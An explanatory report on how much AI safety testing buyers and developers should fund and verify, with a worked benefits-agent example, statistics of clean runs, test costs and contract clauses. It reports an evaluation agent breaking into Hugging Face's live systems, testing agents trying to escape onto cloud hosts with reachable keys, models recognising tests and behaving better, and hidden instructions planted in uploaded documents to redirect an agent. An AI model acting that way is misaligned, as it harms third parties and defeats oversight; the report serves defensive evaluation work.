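# How much AI safety testing developers and buyers should have to pay for and verify

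## Background: who tests AI systems, and who pays

Safety testing uses questions, attacks or trial tasks to learn whether an AI system is likely to cause harm in use. The companies that train the large general-purpose models do most of this testing. Outside researchers and government institutes also test some models, usually with the company's agreement, and some of the agencies and businesses that buy AI systems run their own tests. Purchase contracts often contain safety terms, but these are a poor guide to how much testing anyone has done, because a term costs almost nothing to write and a test can be expensive.

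### Requirement, funding and verification

A safety requirement is a written statement of what a system must or must not do to avoid harm. Funding a test of that requirement means setting aside money, staff time and computing for it. Verification means producing and checking evidence that the system meets the requirement.

Suppose a clinic buys an assistant that answers patients' messages. The contract says the assistant must never disclose one patient's records to another. The price covers the licence, installation and two days of staff training. Nobody has priced a test in which people pose as patients and try to extract someone else's records, and nobody at the clinic is responsible for reviewing the results of such a test. The clinic may be able to claim damages if records leak, but when the assistant goes live, the clinic has no evidence about whether it will leak them.

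More money does not fully solve this problem. If the clinic pays for a test and the supplier reports only that the system passed, the clinic still cannot tell how many attempts the testers made or whether they attacked the version it is about to switch on. Somebody has to check the test records against the clause.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses "verification" in nearly the same sense, to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It uses "evaluation" more broadly, for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. The distinction matters to anyone drafting a contract, because an evaluation score of, say, 67% doesn't show whether a system passed unless someone has written down the score it had to reach.

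### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The supplier, which sells the AI system to the buyer, may be the developer or a separate company that takes a developer's model and adds instructions, software tools and a connection to the buyer's data. The buyer is the agency or company that pays for the system and uses it. If a clinic buys a system from a separate supplier to answer patients, the supplier may know only what the developer has published about the model's testing, and the developer may never learn that its model is answering patients.

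An evaluator is a person or body, inside or outside the developer, that tests an AI system. An independent audit is a check of the developer's safety claims and practices by a body that the developer does not control. Regulators write and enforce rules, and may leave all the testing to others.

A failure can also harm people who signed no contract, such as the clinic's patients, who had no part in setting the price or the terms. In the best-known case of 2026, the harmed party was a company. In July, a system built on models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was being tested on its hacking ability when it found a security loophole and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hugging Face spotted the break-in and shut it down by itself, and that OpenAI took another five days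 to trace the attack to its own test. A safety test caused this harm, which is a reason to include the expense of running a test safely in its cost.

### The main kinds of test

The easiest kind of test to repeat is a benchmark, a scored set of questions. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built one called DualChem with the US government's AI testing institute. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially harmful. Scale kept the questions from the models beforehand, since a model trained on a test's questions can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.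 NIST, the US standards agency, also uses exclusive data to grade models on the evaluation platform that Kelley (2026) described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

A set of test questions finds only the problems its writers thought to ask about. In red-teaming, skilled testers attack the system, looking for any way to make it misbehave and changing their approach as they learn. In 2025 specialists at the US institute attacked an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf and found two previously unknown weaknesses. They at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but further analysis changed their minds. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the episode and credits the collaboration with real improvements in security. If the testers had run out of time a little earlier, they would have reported both flaws as harmless.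 A clean result from red-teaming therefore means little unless the reader knows how long the testers worked and how skilled they were.

Long trials are for agents, the industry's term for systems that act through tools. An agent may run code, browse websites or send messages over many steps, and the harmful step may come late. The evaluator has to build a realistic setting, let the agent work and then study what it did. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of how its GPT-5 model handled long tasks on its own, along with others on deception and hacking. Such trials take time to design. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

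Unlike these tests, checks in the place of use have to involve the buyer's own premises, data or staff. Alex Mallen of the research non-profit Redwood Research, one of the evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said it was very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. For example, a developer can test its model for months without testing the connection to the clinic's patient records, which the supplier added later. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal concentrates on developers, accept that high-risk settings also need their own assessments. They argue that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. The clinic therefore needs evidence from both levels, but it controls only one. It also needs a retest when the model,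 its settings, its tools or its use changes.

### Who does the testing now

Developers are the first to test their systems, and they do more testing than anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal testing but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their own systems best. That is a fair point about knowledge, but it doesn't address motive. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

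Outside evaluators depend mostly on access that developers give voluntarily. According to the same source, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025, and the few with more worked under one-off confidential contracts. Access has since widened at some companies. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, the assessors receive source code, training data, unreleased versions of models and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one type, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests.

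OpenAI still sets the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which staff they speak to. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. OpenAI responded, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged in September. Both judgements seem right, and because OpenAI grants this access voluntarily, it can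 also reduce it.

Public institutes test some models before and after release. The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. AP compares it with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars with dummies inside and publishes the data. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers give the US government access voluntarily. Under an executive order of June 2026, they may give it up to 30 days with a model before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Taylor, who helped to set up the federal effort in 2023, writes that his team had neither the funding nor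 the access to work inside the developers, and that the gap remains.

Less is public about what buyers do. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* mentions that in 2024 the US Department of Defense gave Scale AI a one-year contract to work out how to test the department's language models. Few buyers have the department's resources, and a clinic, for example, is more likely to rely on what its supplier provides.

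The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. This is an overstatement, because public institutes also test AI systems, but it is close to the truth about what a typical buyer can find out before signing a contract.

### Why the payer's interest differs from everyone else's

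A simple inequality shows where the interests part. Let *H* be the harm that a defect would cause, in money, and let *p* be the chance that a test finds the defect in time for someone to fix it. Let *C* be the cost of the test, and let *s* be the share of the harm that would fall on whoever pays for the test. Taking everyone's interests together, the test is worth doing when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

A payer who looks only at its own accounts will do the test when

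*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

Whoever pays for testing will skip a test that costs more than its expected benefit to them, even if the benefit to everyone affected exceeds the cost. For example, a payer that would bear a fifth of the harm will pay only for tests whose total expected benefit is more than five times their cost.

Liability, insurance and the fear of losing customers all raise *s*. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An owner whose boiler exploded stood to lose the boiler and probably the building, whereas the maker of an AI system that leaks a stranger's medical records may lose much less than the stranger.

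Competition can also discourage testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that a careless developer can make much the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and buyers cannot easily tell them apart. They expect audits to reverse this by letting careful companies prove their claims and win sales. That could well happen where buyers ask for proof. It would do less for people who are not customers, because buyers' interests only partly match theirs; a leak would hurt a clinic's patients more than the clinic itself.

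More testing is not always better. Once testers have found the problems they were likely to find, *p* falls with each further test but *C* does not. If the clinic pays for a twentieth test, it has less money for nurses. Testing also causes delay, and a payer who considers only its own interests can test too much, since a buyer afraid of blame may hold back a system that would mostly have benefited others. miclchen reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the gravest risks, and Taylor describes an industry that ships every six months. A few such evaluations, done one after another, would take up much of the time between releases.

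No budget can buy certainty either. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each costing more than the last, and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The values of *p* and *H* are also guesswork for a new system. The inequality is useful for judging which way a payer is likely to lean, but much less useful for setting an exact budget.

### The four things a rule can fix

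A contract clause, a purchasing policy or a statute can correct that lean by fixing one or more of four things.

A testing requirement can fix the amount of money, time or computing to be spent, such as the European code's 20 business days. A fixed amount is easy to budget for and check, but a supplier can use it up on tests that the system is sure to pass.

A buyer, such as a clinic, can specify which tests it requires. The clinic could insist on attempts to extract patient records, so that the supplier cannot substitute a general quiz on medical knowledge. However, lists of tests become outdated, and a developer that knows the list in advance can prepare the system only for those tests.

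A standard that sets the result a system must reach lets the supplier choose the cheapest way to reach it, which is attractive because methods in this field change quickly. But how much a pass means then depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to make the system fail. A system that discloses nothing in ten half-hearted attempts meets the same written standard as one that discloses nothing during two weeks of attempts by experts.

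The rule can also specify who does the testing. In September 2026 six large technology companies pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR quotes the pledge. A developer could satisfy that wording with even a very short engagement.

The party that pays for or performs a test usually decides whatever the rule leaves open. The clinic could close all four gaps with one clause requiring that a tester it chooses spend ten working days trying to extract records from the installed assistant, and that the clinic pay the supplier only if every attempt fails. This would be an acceptance test, which a system must pass before the buyer takes delivery or pays. The clause would still have to specify who pays for the ten days of testing.

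## Working out which tests are needed and what they cost

### From a safety goal to a verification table

A tester cannot measure a goal such as "the system must not harm the people who rely on it" directly, so the drafter lists the ways the system could do harm when the buyer uses it and writes a safety requirement for each. A requirement is clear enough if two people reading the same record of the system's actions would agree on whether the system met it. The drafter then chooses a test in which the harm could happen, sets the pass mark before anyone runs the test, and gets a price for the test.

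The result is a verification table, which lists each requirement with its test, pass mark, tester, cost and payer. An empty cell means the arrangements for verifying that requirement are incomplete.

Buyers are better at specifying what a system must do than what it must not do. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis on undersea drones, found that military programmes often acknowledge prohibitions in their safety analyses but rarely treat them as formal requirements. Fasano and Silva recommend deriving each prohibition from a hazard or a policy, tracing it to the parts of the system that could violate it, testing it in realistic scenarios and checking it again after every update. They reviewed existing literature and cases and did not try the method on a real system, but none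 of the steps is specific to undersea drones.

A system that does nothing never breaks a prohibition. According to the article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of an airline customer-service benchmark. A buyer therefore needs to pair each prohibition with a measure of useful work, and to count a run only if the agent had a real opportunity to break the rule.

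### The running example

The following example, including its prices and pass marks, is invented. A public agency pays $2 million a year for an AI agent that tells people which benefits they can claim. The agent reads documents that claimants upload, looks up their records and prepares draft applications. The agency writes six requirements, R1 to R6.

| | Requirement | Test | Pass mark | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
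| R1 | The agent's advice is accurate | Benefits officers check its answers to 500 questions | At least 95% correct | $10,000 |
| R2 | The agent refuses harmful requests | Testers send 500 requests, such as for help with forging a payslip | At least 98% refused | $10,000 |
| R3 | Error rates are equal across groups | Reviewers check answers to 2,200 claimants in each of two groups | Error rates within 2 percentage points of each other | $40,000 |
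| R4 | The agent resists hostile instructions hidden in documents | Skilled testers spend 400 hours planting instructions in uploaded files | No planted instruction changes what the agent does | $60,000 |
| R5 | The agent stays within its authorised actions | 600 runs, at $100 each, in a copy of the agency's case system | No unauthorised action | $60,000 |
| R6 | R1 and R2 still hold after updates | Testers repeat both tests after each of four updates a year | As for R1 and R2 | $80,000 |
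| | **Total** | | | **$260,000** |

The tests cost a total of 13% of a year's price. The table still needs columns for who does the testing and who pays for it, because the agency has not decided either.

R3 costs four times as much as R1 because comparing two error rates takes far more answers than measuring one. Suppose the agent gets 5% of answers wrong for everybody. If the agency split R1's 500 questions between two groups, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points, which is as large as the gap R3 forbids. With 2,200 answers in each group, the typical gap from luck falls to about 0.7 points.

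R4 deals with a weakness of agents that read other people's documents. A claimant's payslip might contain an instruction in white text to send the claimant's file to an outside address. The agent receives both this instruction and the agency's own instructions as text, and may follow the wrong one.

R6 covers the cost of repeating only R1 and R2. After the first update, the agency's evidence on group differences, hidden instructions and unauthorised actions comes from a version the agency no longer runs. One full round of R1 to R5 costs $180,000, so repeating all five tests after each of four updates would cost $720,000 instead of $80,000. That would raise the total to $900,000, or 45% of the price. Few buyers would pay that, but a contract can limit the expense by requiring each test to be repeated only after the kinds of change that could affect its result.

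### How many clean runs are enough

R5 allows no unauthorised actions, but 600 clean runs do not prove that the agent never takes one. Let *r* be the true share of runs in which the agent oversteps. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which a perfect record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

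Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 600 clean runs, the bound is 3/600, so R5 can show only that the rate of unauthorised actions is probably below 1 in 200. At a rate just under that, the agent would take nearly 500 unauthorised actions a year if it handled 100,000 conversations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 clean runs. At R5's price, those would cost $3 million, which equals a year and a half of the agent's fees.

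A single failure in the 600 runs raises the bound to about 0.8%. The supplier may repair the fault and start again with 600 new runs, which is reasonable if the agency sees the records of every round. Otherwise the supplier could repeat the test until it passed. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of completing one round without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds.

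A fairly good product can still miss the same pass mark. An agent that oversteps on average once in 1,000 runs has only about a 55% chance of completing 600 without a failure. A careful supplier will raise its price to cover that risk, or ask for a test with more runs that allows a failure.

The $3 million figure assumes that every run costs the same, but some costs may not rise with the number of runs. Suppose R5's $100 consists of $10 for computing, $50 for a reviewer's time and $40 as a share of the $24,000 spent building the copy of the case system. The agency needs only one copy however many runs it pays for, so 30,000 runs would cost about $1.8 million. If software did the reviewing, the cost would fall to about $324,000, plus staff time to check the runs it flagged. That is plausible for R5, since software can compare a log of the agent's actions with a list of permissions, but less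 so for R1, because spotting bad advice usually takes someone who knows the benefit rules.

The agency can also rely less on the agent's behaviour by adding a separate component, proposed by Fasano and Silva, that blocks forbidden actions whatever the AI model outputs. If the case system rejects any attempt by the agent's account to change a claimant's bank details, testers can check that block with ordinary software tests for much less than $3 million. This approach works only when a simple program can recognise the forbidden action, so it cannot block misleading advice.

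### When clean runs prove less than they seem to

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, but runs of an AI system often aren't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested AI models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but solved none of 56 other problems in 172 attempts. The results clustered by problem even though budgets and set-ups differed between attempts. A seventh attempt at the problem it had solved six times would have revealed almost nothing about the other 67.

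R5 has the same difficulty if its 600 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated 30 times each. In the worst case the scenario completely determines the outcome, so the agency has only 20 independent trials and the upper bound is about 14%, not 0.5%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective number of trials,

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even a *ρ* of 0.1 reduces 600 runs to about 154, for a bound of about 2%.

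Repeats are still useful, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed on all eight runs of a task. That result lies between the 60% expected if repeats always matched and the less than 2% expected if all runs were independent. The agency should therefore spend most of R5's money on varied scenarios and some of it on repeats.

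Attackers also weaken the inference, because a failure rate describes an average over some mix of cases and an attacker looks for the worst case. An attacker who makes 200 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One who learns from each failure does better. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that letting AI models resubmit answers to very hard academic questions raised their success by 9 percentage points, or by 25 points if the models also learned whether each answer was right. Those models weren't attacking anything, but an attacker who can see whether the benefits agent obeyed has a similar advantage. R4 therefore needs testers who adapt, and its report should state their hours and skill instead of a 3/*n* bound.

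The model may also recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. If the benefits agent recognised half of its 600 runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only 300 runs would be informative, and the bound would double to 1%. If it recognised every run, adding runs would not help. The agency would do better to spend the money on making the tests look ordinary, with believable claimants and untidy documents, and on comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its logs from real use.

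### What tests cost in practice

Computing is often the cheapest part of a test. AI companies charge for it by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task. AISI put the average cost at around $10 a run and the highest below $60. Irregular, a testing company that worked with AISI, paid from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. R5's $100 a run would be very high if it covered only computing.

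The cost rises when an evaluator runs a whole benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives several hundred dollars for a single pass through one set of coding tasks and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on another. Repeating tests to measure reliability multiplies the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that running each of Kapoor and Stroebl's tests eight times would raise the total from $40,000 to about $320,000.

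The same article shows that a buyer can't reliably predict its testing bill from another buyer's. The airline customer-service test, the closest in the article's list to a test of a benefits agent, costs between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and the software around it. An agent that costs more to test isn't necessarily better. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% right, while another that cost $171 got 42%.

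Published costs can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that costs on a public leaderboard differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. Epoch AI made a smaller error in its own accounts because OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra. The testers metered it at an older model's prices, so attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 actually cost $545 to $572. A buyer can avoid most of this uncertainty by paying for a pilot of about 20 runs before setting a budget.

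Ways to economise on testing suit some requirements better than others. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that evaluators can cut the computing for fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Both savings apply to ranking models, which helps buyers choose between products. Neither helps with R5, because a shorter test for a rare failure gives a weaker bound on how often it occurs.

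People cost more than computing in many safety tests. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) lists typical rates of about $100 an hour for specialists who wrote and checked graduate-level science questions, and about $15 an hour for workers who labelled questions about social bias. At $100 an hour, R1's $10,000 pays for 12 minutes of an officer's time on each answer. R3's $40,000 allows about $9 an answer, or five and a half minutes at the same rate, so the reviewers would need a clear answer key. METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled technical work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, R4's $60,000 covers only the 400 hours of attack.

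A human comparison group lets an evaluator judge whether an AI system does better or worse than people at the same work, but it adds to the cost of testing. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of potentially dangerous biological skills, paid qualified biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a comment by one of the METR paper's authors puts the cost of timing people at over $150,000 for a set of 170 tasks, plus further spending on bounties and infrastructure. The benefits agency's table has no comparison group. If its officers also answered R1's 500 questions, at 12 minutes each and $100 an hour, the cost of R1 would double to $20,000. The agency would then know whether a 95% pass mark is stricter or laxer than the standard its own staff meet.

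Realistic test environments can cost more than everything else combined. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's register of contracts, lists a £999,600 award for cyber-attack scenarios, for work between 13 March and 30 April 2025. Under what appears to be the same contract, described in Stotles' *WP 1*, the supplier had to design and build realistic company networks, with tasks resembling a complete attack, that would work with AISI's testing software. Stotles' *AISI DSIT Offensive Cyber Capability and Agent Safeguards Measurement* lists another £440,000 award, partly for testing how easily attackers can get past an agent's safeguards. A separate AISI contract for an outside research and evaluation partner was worth £5 million, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

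These prices are for tests of the most capable models, which a public institute can reuse across many developers. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. A benefits agency doesn't need that kind of testing. If it already has a training copy of its case system, $24,000 is a believable price for adapting it. If it has to build a copy from scratch, that could cost more than all six tests.

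Tests also need to be replaced over time. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. R1's questions should stay useful for longer, provided the supplier never sees them, but the agency will need new ones whenever benefit rules change.

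### Keeping a test away from the real world

In 2026, badly isolated tests reached real organisations, including Hugging Face, in a break-in that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as accidental. The benefits agent could do damage even without being able to hack. During a test of R5, it might email real claimants or change a real payment, and a successful attack under R4 might send a real person's file to a stranger. To prevent this, the agency has to pay for invented records, separate passwords, a blocked connection to the outside world and someone with the authority to stop the test.

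Epoch AI's mathematics test is fairly strictly isolated. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two sealed software environments without network access, one in which the model works and another in which a program checks its proofs. Because the model could not look anything up online, the testers gave it an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A benefits agent would similarly need stand-ins for the tax records and email service it normally uses. Cheap stand-ins might let the model recognise that it is being tested, which can make the results less reliable.

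Capable agents are getting harder to isolate. Slater told Axios that his company's agents try to escape onto the cloud systems that host them, using whatever access keys they can reach. He also argued that only environments resembling real systems can show what an agent could do in practice. Making a test more realistic therefore tends to make isolation harder, because a more realistic environment usually contains more ways out.

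The cost of a test also includes its remaining risk. If a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 million of damage outside the test environment, its expected cost is $5,000 more than the invoice. This hardly matters for R5, but it can be decisive for a test that prompts a powerful model to attack computer networks.

### How results change with the computing budget

How much computing an agent may use during a test affects what testers find. Epoch AI's Erdős problems show this clearly because a solution counts only if a program accepts the proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a benchmark run in which five models each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems and the other four models solved none. That run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets.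 Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a cost of over $220,000.

A reader who knew only the fixed-budget result would have thought Astra could solve only 2 of the 68 problems. One of the three later successes came during the benchmark run itself, when the metering error let Astra spend $405 on a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly excluded it from the score because it broke the $300 limit, but Astra clearly could solve the problem. The extra attempts were unsystematic, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from larger budgets and how much from trying again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

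AISI found a similar effect in hacking tests, where a misleadingly low score is dangerous because it gives false reassurance. In its March work, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* added a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a hacking task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

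More computing does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones across several benchmarks:

| What the benchmark tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
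| Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the gain in software engineering was small partly because the typical budget was already generous. AISI reports gains of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The medical result is more informative, because a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak. Kapoor and Stroebl even found that setting models to reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of their runs.

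These findings suggest that the benefits agency can keep R1 cheap, since advice on benefits resembles medical advice more than hacking, but not R4 and R5. An agent that fills in forms and searches records over many steps may find an unauthorised shortcut only late in a long run. If real sessions can last 200 steps and the test stops at 30, the agency has not tested the last 170. The test should allow at least as much computing as the agent will have in use, and any attacking software in R4 should have as much as a determined attacker could afford. A contract that caps the computing for each run below those levels limits what R4 and R5 can find, however many runs the agency pays for.

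Irregular proposes choosing the budget for an attack test by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget nearly every attempt fails, so the cost per success is very high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money only prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible limit for each attempt. In R4 the agency could also use the figure to gauge the danger. If a successful attack costs $50 on average and yields a file worth $500 to a thief, the agency should expect attacks.

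But the low point is not always the right limit. If a single success would be a disaster, the evaluator needs to know whether the model can succeed at all, even at a high cost. For such cases, AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. Test reports should at least state the budget and whether results were still improving when it ran out.

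### When to stop testing

It makes sense to keep testing until the next test would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. This is the earlier inequality, *p* × *H* > *C*, where *H* is still the harm to everyone but *p* is now the chance that the next test finds a defect the previous tests missed.

Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a defect that causes unauthorised actions, that the defect would cause $2 million of harm, and that R5's 600 runs would reveal it 80% of the time. The expected benefit of the test is 0.10 × 0.80 × $2 million, or $160,000, well above its $60,000 cost. If all the runs are clean, the chance that the defect exists falls to about 2.2%. Another 600 runs, with new scenarios, would then have an expected benefit of only about $35,000 and cost another $60,000, so the agency should stop testing.

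The answer depends heavily on guesses. If the harm were $4 million, a second round would be worth about $70,000, and the agency should pay for it but not for a third. The agency can at least write down its guesses so that others can challenge them, and repeat the calculation with higher and lower figures. If every reasonable set of figures gives the same answer, it doesn't matter much that the guesses are inaccurate.

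For some requirements, the calculation can't be done honestly. With R4, the chance of harm depends on how many people attack the agent and how hard they try, and both could change as soon as someone publishes a successful method. With R1, a person whom the agent wrongly tells not to apply may never find out about the error, so the agency may have no complaints to estimate the harm from. R3 is different because, where the law requires equal treatment, the agency can't excuse unequal error rates by showing that the test would have cost more than the expected compensation.

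The rule also fails for the gravest dangers of the most capable models, such as help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the chance. Guesses of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million may be equally defensible, but they give answers that differ by a factor of 1,000.

In these cases somebody has to set the tolerable failure rate before seeing the price of the test. The 3/*n* rule then gives the minimum number of failure-free runs needed to test for ordinary failures, while an attack test needs a minimum number of hours of skilled work instead. If the agency will tolerate at most 1 unauthorised payment change in 10,000 cases but cannot afford enough runs to verify that rate, it should leave payment changes to its staff.

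## Finding the contract terms that leave requirements untested

A verification table lists the tests a buyer needs, but the contract determines whether anyone has to run them. A supplier could promise to meet all six of the benefits agency's requirements, and the year could still end without either side having tested any of them. The wording that allows this rarely looks suspicious, and most of it serves a sensible purpose.

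A reviewer can find such wording by checking, for each row of the table, whether the draft contract states who must run the test, what money pays for it, the deadline and the consequence if the test doesn't happen. If any of these is missing, the test depends on goodwill. The term that causes the problem may be far from the requirement, in the price schedule, the acceptance procedure or a list of standard clauses that the contract includes only by number.

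### Caps on money, hours or computing

A test budget cap may be a sum of money, a number of tester-hours or a limit on how much the testers can use the model. Phrases such as "not to exceed", "up to" and "maximum" indicate a cap.

The usual reason for a cap is to make the price certain. Red-teaming has no natural end, so a supplier that quotes a fixed price has to assume some number of hours. Problems arise when a contract sets both a pass mark and a cap but doesn't specify which takes priority if the money runs out before the pass mark is met.

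A cap can also remove more evidence than its size suggests. The agency's test for unauthorised actions, R5, costs $60,000: $24,000 to build a copy of the case system and $60 for each of 600 runs. If the contract caps the test at $30,000, only $6,000 remains after the copy is built, which pays for 100 runs, a sixth of the original number. If the agent takes no unauthorised action in those runs, the supplier could still truthfully report that result, but the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3% instead of the 0.5% that 600 clean runs would give.

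Limits on computing are the hardest to notice because they may come from the ordinary terms of service. If the agency's subscription allows 2,000 requests a day, its testers and staff share that allowance unless the contract gives the testers a separate one.

### Work that stops when the funds run out

Some government contracts reimburse the contractor's costs instead of paying a set price. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US federal purchases, has two standard clauses that limit what the government will pay under such contracts. The Limitation of Cost clause, 52.232-20, is for fully funded contracts, and the Limitation of Funds clause, 52.232-22, is for those the government funds in instalments.

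Both work in much the same way. The contractor promises to use its best efforts to finish the work within the estimated cost. It must warn the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, when it expects that within the next 60 days its total costs will pass 75% of the estimate or of the allotted funds. The officer can then raise the limit in writing. If the officer doesn't, the government owes nothing above the limit, and the contractor may stop there even if the work is unfinished.

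Suppose an agency orders a custom-built agent for $2 million, of which $200,000 is for safety tests at the end. If development costs 10% more than the planned $1.8 million, only $20,000 is left when testing begins. The contractor can spend that and stop work without breaching the contract.

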